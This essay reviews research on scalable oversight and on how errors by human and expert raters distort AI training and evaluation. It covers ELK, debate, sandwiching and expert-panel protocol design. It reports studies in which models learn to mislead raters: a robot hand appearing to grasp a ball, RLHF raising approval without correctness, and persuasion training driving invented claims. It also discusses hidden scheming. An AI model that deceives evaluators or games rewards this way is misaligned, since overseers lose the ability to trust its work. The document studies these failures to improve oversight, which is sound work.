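Random mistakes do limited harm. Suppose doctors approve 80% of a model's correct diagnoses and 20% of its wrong ones, and their mistakes are unrelated to the case. The model still receives four times as much reward on average for a correct diagnosis as for a wrong one, and the mistakes mostly cancel out over many examples.

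Mistakes that follow a pattern do not cancel out. The cardiologists who judge heart valves by pressure miss severe narrowing in 30 of 100 patients. If they approve only diagnoses that match their own, they will approve 70 diagnoses from a model that is always right and all 100 from a model that judges by pressure as they do. Training therefore pushes the model towards their mistake, and more labels from similar doctors strengthen the effect. The mistake only has to be predictable from the patient's notes for this to happen, even if the model has no goal of pleasing the doctors.

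*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case from 2017. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it.

### Reporting the truth or what a person would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general form of the problem. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The model's internal state could then contain information about the tampering that the footage doesn't show.

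To extract that information, developers could train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether a diamond is still safe. The reporter might become a "direct translator", which turns what the model represents into an answer, or a "human simulator", which answers as a person watching the footage would. If people label only scenes they fully understand, both kinds of reporter score perfectly. They differ when a thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage, because the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

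Errors in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those errors and a direct translator does not. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, likewise argues that a model is more likely to learn to predict what humans think when human biases are more visible in its training data. But it also points out that predicting what humans think is not easy, since the model still has to learn to reason as they do.

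Some proposed remedies reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict from the footage. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample: a reporter that uses the model's internal state as a random seed to pick a scenario that a person would consider possible. Its answers vary but are no more truthful. These arguments show that such a reporter could score well, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce one.

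### Evidence that training can mislead raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on human feedback raised human evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points on question-answering and programming tasks but barely changed correctness. Evaluators also made more errors. On the question-answering task, they marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence, so training the model had made its graders less well calibrated. When the researchers used a more accurate reward, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the problem.

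More recent studies find similar side effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of replies with the top rating to more than 80%. On questions about politics, it also increased weasel words by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, with smaller increases in unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These figures don't show how many evaluators came to believe something false.

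*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used a more extreme reward, based only on how far a model shifted a listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, one model went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six. Its rate of using false information reached nearly 100% with the stubborn listener, compared with 73% with a neutral one. A sceptical grader who can't check facts might therefore encourage more invention, but an expert who can check some of the claims would reduce the incentive to invent them.

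### Modelling what evaluators believe

Lang and Forré propose that developers interpret a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened. In the robot example, the developer would treat approval as a reward for grasping the ball, even though the hand had not grasped it.

They apply the same idea to security flaws in computer code. Suppose an evaluator gives 4 points to code that works and subtracts 10 if it has a security flaw. She rates two working programs, both with flaws, but notices only the first flaw:

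| Program | Contents | What she notices | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −6 |
| B | Works, has a flaw | Works | 4 |

Suppose a learning system already has the value the expert places on working code, which is 4 points. If it took her rating of program B at face value, it would infer that flaws don't matter to her. If it accounted for her having missed B's flaw, it would learn nothing about flaws from that rating, which would fit any penalty or even a bonus. Her rating of program A, where she caught the flaw, shows that the penalty is 10 points, because −6 − 4 = −10. Her mistake about B does no harm if she catches some flaws and the system can identify which ones she caught.

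Lang and Forré prove a general version of this result. In their model, each rating is the sum of the values the evaluator places on features, weighted by how strongly she believes each feature is present. Her values can be recovered if adding and subtracting her beliefs about the rated examples can reproduce every combination of features that might occur.

Nobody could write down an exact model of an evaluator's beliefs, so Lang and Forré allow a broader model that "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every pairing of values and ratings that the true one can. They suggest building it from a large AI model's internal representations, but have not tested this.

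The method is better suited to learning what experts want than what is true. Unless the system has information that program B contains a flaw, it cannot distinguish the evaluator's belief from the facts. It could learn that cardiologists want severe narrowing treated, but it would need another source of information to identify the 30 valves they misjudge. If that source is a model's internal representations, developers again need a way to extract the information accurately.

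### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't reliably judge unaided. Researchers need to test these methods before they have to depend on them, and in 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to do this.

Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work from the model by questioning or retraining it, without help from experts. When the non-experts are convinced they have succeeded, experts check the results against what careful expert supervision would have achieved. If the results fall short, the researchers revise the method and repeat the experiment. They hope to find methods that work on the first attempt, so that people can eventually use them where no expert could check the result.

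Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could interact with the model only through chat, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The questions came from the MMLU benchmark and from QuALITY, whose questions are about stories too long to read within the five-minute limit.

| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
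|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

In a study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model beat both the model alone and people working alone. But when the participants' combined answer to an MMLU question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. The study excluded two of the ten participants because they did better alone than the model did.

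In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts. On MMLU, participants who got a question right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who got it wrong, and participants did best when they did not consult it at all. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

That strategy could produce the whole MMLU gain. Suppose people know the answer to 43% of the questions and guess among four options on the others. Alone, they would get about 57% right. If they accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions too, they would get

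0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

This is almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues measured, although nobody in the example evaluates anything the model wrote. The strategy also stops working as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time and people were right on only 90% of the questions they thought they knew, the combination would score about 93%, worse than the model alone. The QuALITY result is harder to explain this way, because participants had no time to read the stories but could ask the model for quotations and check them against the text.

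### How a faulty yardstick changes the measured gain

Sandwiching treats the experts' answers as correct. If the experts' mistakes are independent of everyone else's, the measured gain is smaller than the true gain, for the same reason that a faulty answer key shrinks the measured gap between two models. With yes-or-no questions and experts who are right 80% of the time, a true improvement in accuracy from 60% to 85% would be measured as an improvement from 56% to 71%.

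When non-experts share the experts' mistakes, the worse oversight method can instead score higher. Suppose the experts are wrong on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and researchers test two methods that each help non-experts answer 72 of the other 80 correctly. With the first method, the non-experts repeat the experts' mistake on 18 of the 20. With the second, they answer 18 of the 20 correctly. Graded against the experts' answers, the first method scores 90 and the second 74, but the correct scores are 74 and 90.

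| | Truly right | Match the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 60 | 56 |
| First method | 74 | 90 |
| Second method | 90 | 74 |

The first method appears to add 34 points but really adds 14, while the second appears to add 18 but really adds 30, so researchers would choose the worse method. This could easily happen if the model had learned the experts' misconceptions from their writing and passed them on to the non-experts.

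### Confirmation bias among people who check AI

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could rely on what they already knew. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

In the first experiment, described in full in an extended version of the paper (2025), 192 participants each answered four questions. They gave an answer and a probability, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. When asked directly, the model was right on three of each person's four questions.

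Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its direct answers. Accuracy was 73% among those who had read both arguments and 69% among the others. The arguments helped when the model's direct answer was wrong, though this comparison was not planned in advance. People who read the arguments also trusted the model less when it was right, and their final probabilities scored slightly worse overall.

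For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, a participant stated a probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and revised the probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final probability. Half the participants also received six research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer.

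The extra guidance did not improve accuracy. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for the model. Domain experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

On average, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Some increase is reasonable when a search finds nothing against an answer. Suppose research exposes half of the model's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If a search finds no problem, the chance that the answer is right rises from 75% to 86%. But the researcher would reject the wrong answers that her research exposed, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 43%. Participants' average confidence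 in wrong answers rose, so they probably either missed contrary evidence or gave too much weight to evidence that fitted the model's answer. Several wrote that they had accepted the answer because they found nothing that contradicted it.

These participants were not experts, and the models are now old. A specialist would know better where to look for a mistake, but a newer model might make fewer mistakes that a search could expose. The result is most relevant to experts who work outside their own field or who read a model's answer before forming their own.

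### Debate with a judge who is sometimes wrong

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a model trained to predict people's judgments. Supporters hope that exposing a flaw in a false claim is easier than proving a true one, which would give honest debaters the advantage. A debate can also narrow a large dispute to a small point that the judge can settle.

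Debate still relies on the judge's beliefs about the disputed point. In 1985 a debater could have defended flecainide by arguing that suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths. A cardiologist would probably have agreed, and the opponent would have had no trial to cite against it.

Debate may also favour answers that are easy to defend. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting the next word in a document. A model may identify the most likely word from thousands of small patterns it can't put into words, but have a neat argument for a different word. Debate would reward it for choosing the word it can argue for. The paper also notes that a judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Most studies of debate would count that as a success because they record only the verdict.

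Hilton and Irving (2025), writing for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), propose a debate that can tolerate some human errors. They assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and, if the debate reaches one of them, replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

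Suppose ε is 1%. If Alice's argument depends on a single human answer, Bob can include that question in his set and defeat her. She needs an argument with enough separate support to hold up whichever 1% he chooses. If both debaters have unlimited ability, she can win exactly when such an argument exists.

The guarantee depends on which questions the 1% error rate covers. Cardiologists might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, with all of their errors concerning patients with weak hearts. But debaters trained to win could steer most debates towards those patients, and the cardiologists would then be wrong on most of the questions they received. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

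A reader of the proposal objected that nobody can measure ε on questions where the truth is unknown. One reply was that developers could estimate it by giving larger teams of experts more time and comparing their answers with the originals. This would find careless errors but not errors the experts share. The other was that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error they could guard against while keeping the system useful, not how much error there was.

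Developers can partly check people's accuracy by using questions with known answers. If people answered 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, developers could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1% for questions of that kind. They would still have to assume that people do equally well on questions nobody can check.

The same reader also worried that the rule could be too strict. If the 1% covers questions on every subject, all the questions relevant to one narrow claim could fit inside it. Bob could then replace every answer Alice needed, and she would lose even when she was right. Measuring the 1% within a narrower subject would avoid this, but people may be wrong about far more than 1% of the questions in a subject they find difficult.

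### Judging automated alignment research

Some AI developers hope to use AI agents to research how to make later, more capable systems safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this approach could fail even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Irving is also an author of that paper.

The concern is tasks that have no clear measure of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is judging how much an honesty test reveals about how a system will behave once it has real power. Nobody can safely check this by letting a possibly dangerous system cause harm. Training agents on reviewers' approval would teach them to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so those that remain would tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents might also make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, and produce more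 papers than anyone could review carefully.

Reviewers can go wrong when they combine papers, even if each paper is sound. Suppose they initially assign a 20% chance that a new system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a hidden goal. Ten papers then report reassuring results. Each paper would certainly report such a result if the system were safe, and would have a 50% chance of reporting one if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

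But suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, all ten results would be reassuring whether or not the system was scheming. The probability of ten reassuring results from a scheming system is then

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance that the system is scheming falls only to about 2.5%. Reviewers who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100.

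Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current oversight methods solve this problem. Debate and similar methods break a hard question into easier ones, but some of the easier questions still require judgment, and the answers are often probabilities with correlated errors. Developers could instead train agents on related tasks with checkable results, such as predicting the outcomes of experiments, and hope that the skill carries over, but they could not easily tell whether it had.

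Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research, but this claim is untested. Some strange AI mistakes may be unusually easy to spot. AI agents also beat 28 researchers' ideas for reducing faults in small models, which shows that automated research can work when there is a reliable score. However, Bowkis and colleagues worry least about such cases. They suggest testing their claim by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help.

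### Experts who can only rule answers out

A specialist who can't solve a problem may still know that some answers are wrong. For example, a cardiologist might not know why a patient keeps fainting but be sure that the cause isn't his heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

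Suppose each question has K possible answers and a different specialist is responsible for each answer. For every question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether their answer is the correct one. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out that specialist's answer. The evaluator then counts how often the model chose an answer that the specialist ruled out.

When the model is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. A randomly chosen wrong option will be that one with probability 1/(K − 1). If the model's accuracy is A, it therefore picks the ruled-out option with frequency

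h = (1 − A)/(K − 1), so A = 1 − (K − 1)h

With four options and h = 0.05, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%, and calculating it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer to any of these questions.

These labels contain less information than ordinary ones, so an evaluator needs more of them. To match the precision of n ordinary labels requires

n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

labels that rule an option out. For this model, that is about 3.4 times as many. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it would be 71 times as many.

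The formula works only if the choice is random. Suppose the model always picks the most tempting wrong answer when it makes a mistake, and experts feel able to rule out only the other two. The model would never choose an option they had ruled out, so the formula would put its accuracy at 100% instead of 85%.

Specialists' mistakes also have a large effect. Suppose specialists wrongly reject the correct answer 10% of the time when it is the option assigned to them, and make no other errors. Out of 1,000 questions with four options, they would correctly rule out 750 wrong answers and mistakenly rule out 25 right ones. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would choose the ruled-out option on about 59 of those 775 questions, and the formula would estimate its accuracy at 77%. The cardiologists who judge valves by pressure would make this kind of error by confidently ruling out severe narrowing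 in patients with weak hearts.

Yin and colleagues tested the method with specialist answers generated from existing answer keys. With 300 such labels per run, the average estimate on a set of medical exam questions was 92.67%, compared with 92.66% from the full key. On MMLU-Pro, the average was also close, but individual runs varied by about 12 points. They then used the estimates to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed several hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

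These tests confirm that the method works when specialists follow the procedure and make no mistakes. Yin and colleagues suggest extending it to biased and uncertain experts. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of answers, so it is better suited to choosing between diagnoses than to explaining why a man fainted. An evaluator could list several possible mechanisms and ask specialists to rule them out, but the results would be misleading if the list omitted the true mechanism.

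## Designing evaluations around fallible experts

Experts will make mistakes, but an evaluator can design the grading to expose some of them and reduce the harm from the rest. Suppose a laboratory deletes a gene, G, from a line of cells, and the cells start to crawl faster. A model generates the explanation that protein G normally restrains an enzyme, K, and that without G, K loosens the attachments holding each cell in place. Twelve biologists must grade 40 such explanations, each about a different gene edit.

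### Restating explanations as predictions

No experiment could show that a mark out of five was wrong, so the evaluator asks a biologist outside the panel to restate each explanation as three predictions. For gene G, these might be:

- Edited cells contain at least 50% more active K than unedited cells.
- A drug that blocks K returns edited cells to within 10% of normal speed.
- Putting a working copy of G back into edited cells also returns them to within 10% of normal speed.

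The second prediction would probably fail if G slowed cells through some other enzyme, and the third if the edit had also damaged a neighbouring gene. Another biologist should check that the explanation implies each prediction, because a badly chosen threshold could make a correct explanation fail. These predictions test whether the mechanism operates in the cell, but not whether the model relied on it.

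*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of about 96,000 similar questions from published studies, including gene-editing screens. A model reads a series of results and states the probability that a hypothesis is true. Without special training, models scored about as well as a forecaster who always states the base rate. The evaluator should compare her biologists with such a forecaster too, because good calibration alone does not show that they know any biology.

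### What the seed items cost

The seed items are predictions in the same format as the 120 target predictions, about edits that partner laboratories have tested but whose results are not yet published. Hanea and Nane note that experts can often recognise a seed about the past, whereas a forecast does not stand out, so seeds based on unpublished results are easier to hide among the targets.

The number of seeds depends on how small a difference between graders the evaluator wants to detect. If two graders are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and each answers her own set of yes-or-no items, each needs about

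n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a grader who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time takes about 97 items per grader, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both graders answer the same items and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 70 items are enough. Distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 683 items per grader if their errors are independent.

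For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of experts' time turning recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 reviewed prediction questions, or about $830 and 18 hours per question. At that rate, 97 seeds would cost about $80,000, not counting the experiments themselves. Each biologist would also spend about 15 hours answering the seeds if they took 9.1 minutes per item, as the researchers whom Wen and colleagues asked to predict AI results did. But because the seeds measure the biologists and not the model, the evaluator can reuse the scores when the same panel grades the next model, provided that model's explanations are not much harder to judge.

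An evaluation designer can learn more from each item by asking experts for a probability. Suppose two biologists are both right on 75% of the seed questions, whose answers are already known. One is 75% sure of every answer. The other is 95% sure of half her answers and 55% sure of the rest, and is right that often in each half. Yes-or-no answers would show the same accuracy for both, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.19 and 0.15.

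Probabilities also help to distinguish the grader who is right 90% of the time from the one who is right 75% of the time. A yes or no records only which side of 50% a grader's evidence fell on, while a probability also records how far from 50% it fell. For each grader, the evaluator can divide the average log-odds given to the correct answers by the standard deviation of those log-odds. Overconfidence that multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor does not change this ratio. If the log-odds follow a bell curve, the ratio is 1.28 for the better grader and 0.67 for the other, and about 65 items per grader are enough to tell them apart.

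*SciPredict* offers some evidence that scientists can make such distinctions. Its experts answered only about 20% of the questions correctly, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered impossible to predict without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the result. Sehwag and colleagues call the experts strongly calibrated, but the experts gave ratings from 1 to 5, not probabilities, so the result shows only that they could tell which questions were easier. Because their overall accuracy was only about 20%, no more than about a fifth of their answers can have had the top rating, unless accuracy at some other rating was below 5%.

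### Two private estimates and a discussion

The evaluator finalizes the predictions and instructions before anyone starts. Each biologist then works alone and gives a probability and a short reason for every item. The group discusses the items with the widest spread of answers, and everyone privately gives a second probability, as in the IDEA procedure. The evaluator keeps both sets of answers. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) has a similar rule in its plan for checking labels. A third expert settles disagreements, but the original labels and the record of the decision are kept. Since the seeds have known answers, the evaluator can also check whether discussion made the pooled probabilities more accurate.

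In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) recommend a related workflow based on their experience building a model for legal and tax work. Experts first practise on a batch of deliberately difficult cases, compare their labels, and help revise the instructions. They then label the full set independently and discuss only the disputed items, and a neutral expert decides any they can't resolve. Chen and colleagues also advise matching experts to narrow specialties, since a biologist who studies immune cells might be a poor choice for explanations about skin cells. They cite an analysis in which 77% of published guidelines for human evaluation had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, such as an undefined term or an unclear scale.

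Most of this advice suits the gene-edit task. However, Chen and colleagues want higher agreement and treat the reconciled labels as correct, and experts can agree on a wrong answer. The evaluator should use discussion to fix misreadings and share evidence, and leave any remaining disagreement unresolved.

### When to use equal weights

With about a hundred seeds that resemble the targets, the evaluator can weight the biologists by their seed scores. Equal weights are the sensible default when she has only a few seeds, when the seeds test a different kind of judgment, or when the scores differ no more than they would by chance. When every expert is very badly calibrated, the standard method may give all the weight to the least bad one, and Hanea and Nane think an equally weighted combination is likely to be much better.

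Wen and colleagues' study shows how easily luck can look like skill. As a group, their researchers did no better than guessing. Counting only the best scorer of the five on each topic raised accuracy to 60%, which Wen and colleagues present as a ceiling for human performance. But each topic had only about nine pairs, and the best of five people guessing independently on nine pairs would average about 69%. The 60% is therefore no evidence that any of these researchers could predict results, and an evaluator who gave the top scorers extra weight could expect no benefit on new pairs.

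### Keeping the distribution as the label

Suppose that, after discussion, seven biologists put the chance that blocking K slows the cells at 95%, and five put it at 35%. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 70%. The evaluator stores all twelve answers as the label, because the average alone would hide the fact that the panel has split into two camps. A majority label would lose even more, since it would record only "true". The table shows how three models' Brier scores would compare on such predictions, if the 70% is calibrated:

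| Model's probability | Score against the majority label | Expected score against the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Lower scores are better, so scoring against the majority label favors the most overconfident model. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes a similar problem with ties. If equal numbers of listeners hear anger and fear in a recording and the label is anger, a model that predicts fear is marked wrong.

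*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training models on the full spread of experts' answers, because persistent disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in what the experts are labelling. That is plausible when they are labelling the meaning of a sentence. But whether the drug will return the cells to near-normal speed has a definite answer, so the spread in the biologists' probabilities reflects what they don't know. Once somebody runs the experiment, its result should replace those probabilities.

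### Disputes about values and items nobody can test

Some disagreements concern what a good explanation is. Suppose seven biologists accept a speculative step if the model labels it as speculation, while five want only steps with direct evidence. They score two models out of 100:

| | Seven who accept labelled speculation | Five who do not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 63 |
| Model B | 60 | 68 | 63 |

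Each group has a clear favourite, but the averages make the models look equally good. The evaluator should publish the scores under each standard and leave out the average. Better still, she can write down both standards in advance and ask all twelve biologists to apply each in turn. If they still disagree under the same standard, the cause is probably a misreading, an unclear rule or a disagreement about the facts.

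For matters of degree, she can ask the biologists to mark every rating they consider reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. Usually, each rater must choose one rating, and the judges are compared with a single combined answer. This approach selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by methods that allow several reasonable ratings.

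Other claims have factual answers that no experiment is likely to reveal. For example, the model's output might also include the claim that G evolved to help embryos heal wounds. The evaluator can't write seeds for claims like this, so she marks the claims as unvalidated, gives the biologists equal weights, and keeps the results out of the main score.

### When a confident model contradicts the label

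A strong model's apparent errors can be errors in the label, as in FrontierMath, so the evaluator should set a rule for rechecks in advance. If the model assigns a probability of at least 95% to an outcome and the panel assigns it less than 20%, two biologists who have not seen the item recheck it. They see the arguments for both answers without learning which came from the model. The evaluator also sends them items on which the model and panel agree, so that they can't infer from a recheck request that the panel was wrong. If the experiment is cheap, the evaluator should pay to run it instead, because the new biologists may share the panel's mistake.

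Rechecking only disagreements can make a model's score less accurate. Suppose the panel's majority is wrong on 10 of 100 predictions, the model is also wrong on 10, and they share six of these errors. The model matches the panel on 92. A perfect recheck of the eight disagreements would correct four of the panel's errors and raise the model's score to 96, although the model is right on only 90. The evaluator also needs to recheck a random sample of the agreements. Rechecking 46 of the 92 would, on average, reveal about three of the six shared errors.

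### Using AI to extend expert labels

AI can help choose which items experts should review. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models label what tutors said to pupils, using early instructions from two education experts. The experts then each labelled 60 cases on which the models disagreed and gave their reasons, without seeing the models' answers. Another model used these labels and reasons to rewrite the instructions. With the new instructions, the models' combined labels matched the experts' on 64.9% of a separate set, compared with 53.4% for the early instructions and 57.8% for a version the experts had refined over six months. The extra work took each expert less than three hours.

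When the experts instead edited instructions that a model had drafted, the match was at most 53.7%. This fits the worry that reviewers anchor on a draft. But the editing took less than an hour and covered different labels, so He and colleagues caution that their study does not isolate the effect of how experts gave their input. The method also misses any case where all six models make the same mistake.

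In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) use expert labels to build an automated judge of AI answers about the news. Senior specialists explained how they would assess sample answers, and a small group turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts applied the standards, a senior expert settled their disagreements, and developers adjusted the judge until it reproduced the resulting labels. On about 160 new answers, two experts agreed fairly well about which were politically neutral (an alpha of 0.72), and the judge matched the experts' final label on 86%.

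Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write their own standards for rating sources. The expert-based judge agreed with the experts on which sources were poor with a kappa of 0.79, compared with only 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' versions. They conclude that a capable model alone cannot close the gap. However, the developers had tuned the expert-based judge on labels that used the experts' own categories, whereas the agents had seen no labels. The gap shows that a judge needs information from a panel to reproduce its scheme, but not that the scheme is right or that the experts' reasoning helped more than their labels did.

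Success here means matching the experts. Neutrality may have no firmer standard, but the gene edits have experimental results. If the biologists' verdicts were right on 85% of yes-or-no predictions, and a judge matched those verdicts 86% of the time with errors independent of theirs, the judge would be right only about 75% of the time. It could also repeat the panel's shared mistakes in every later evaluation. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that consensus is not objective truth, that an equally qualified panel might set different targets, and that a single label discards ambiguity. The evaluator of the gene edits can guard against mistaking consensus for truth by keeping some seeds out of the judge's development and scoring both the judge and the biologists against the experimental results for those seeds.

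*The RAT* (2026) found that even a large number of automated labels could not replace a modest number of human labels when the judge often accepted bad answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound explanations, and a small human check estimates that it accepts between 45% and 55% of unsound ones. If it accepts 70% of a huge batch, the sound share of that batch could be anywhere from 43% to 56%. Narrowing that range would take more human labels rather than more automated ones. The human labels also have to be stable. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that when human scores were unstable, a correction towards them depended on which people had supplied them.

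If an evaluator keeps labels as distributions and wants a model to label more items the same way, she has to test how well it predicts distributions separately from how well it predicts majority labels. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), models predicted how annotators would split better when asked to state a distribution, but predicted the majority label better when their answers were sampled repeatedly.

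Assistance for the biologists themselves needs a similar check. Bridgers (2024) warned in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about an AI fact-checking assistant, that assisted raters can improve on average and still do worse than they would alone on the items the assistant gets wrong. The seeds would let the evaluator report results on those items separately.

### What to publish

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a model to extract details of 2,667 human labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing. The papers often reported how researchers recruited annotators and the number of items labelled, but they often omitted annotator training, the handling of disagreements and the level of agreement, especially when people were evaluating models.

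*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. For full credit, a developer has to state the graders' qualifications and affiliations, how it recruited them, whether they knew which answers came from a model, how many graded each item, how it settled disagreements, and how much they agreed. If a model did the grading, the developer has to say whether anyone compared its grading with that of human experts or another automated grader.

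The STREAM checklist does not ask for seed scores or results under different weights. For the gene-edit evaluation, a full account would include:

- how the evaluator found and chose the twelve biologists, and any ties they have to the developer
- the typical time per item
- each biologist's seed scores, without names, and the source of the seeds
- agreement before and after discussion
- the model's results under equal weights, under performance weights, and without the most heavily weighted biologist
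- separate results for value disputes and unvalidated items

In one of STREAM's sample texts, graders discuss disputed questions and exclude those they cannot agree on. This probably removes some of the hardest questions, so evaluators who do this should also report results with those questions included.

Hanea and Nane recommend publishing every question, but that would reveal the seed questions, which are meant to be secret. The evaluator could release them when the laboratories publish their results. Until then, she could use the arrangement that McCaslin and colleagues suggest for hazardous details, in which an independent body sees the material and the public report includes that body's statement.

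### Which steps researchers have tested on AI

Some steps in this protocol have support from AI evaluation, while others rest mainly on risk analysis and forecasting:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recheck labels that strong models contradict | Audits of AI benchmarks found many wrong answers |
| Allow several reasonable ratings | Guerdan and colleagues showed that it can change which automated judge looks best |
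| Have experts label disputed cases before they see AI answers | He and colleagues' study, with two experts |
| Ask for probabilities | Mostly risk studies and forecasting; *SciPredict* shows that scientists know which results are easier to predict |
| Weight by seed scores | Risk studies for people; in AI evaluation, panels of language models |
| Discuss between two private estimates | Forecasting tournaments; discussion did not raise overall agreement on TASTE |
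| Grade explanations through predictions | The logic of causal experiments; no direct comparison with ordinary grading |

*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AISI's research agenda, lists several of these steps as open questions, including whether developers could improve alignment by giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters, pooling answers weighted by confidence, or letting raters talk before they decide.

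The evaluator could help answer such questions by paying for experiments on 30 of the 120 target predictions, chosen at random after the biologists have finished. She could then compare the results with the biologists' first and second estimates, combined with equal weights and with performance weights, and with ordinary scores out of five from a separate panel. Thirty results would be enough to detect only large differences, but several projects that used the same protocol could pool their results.
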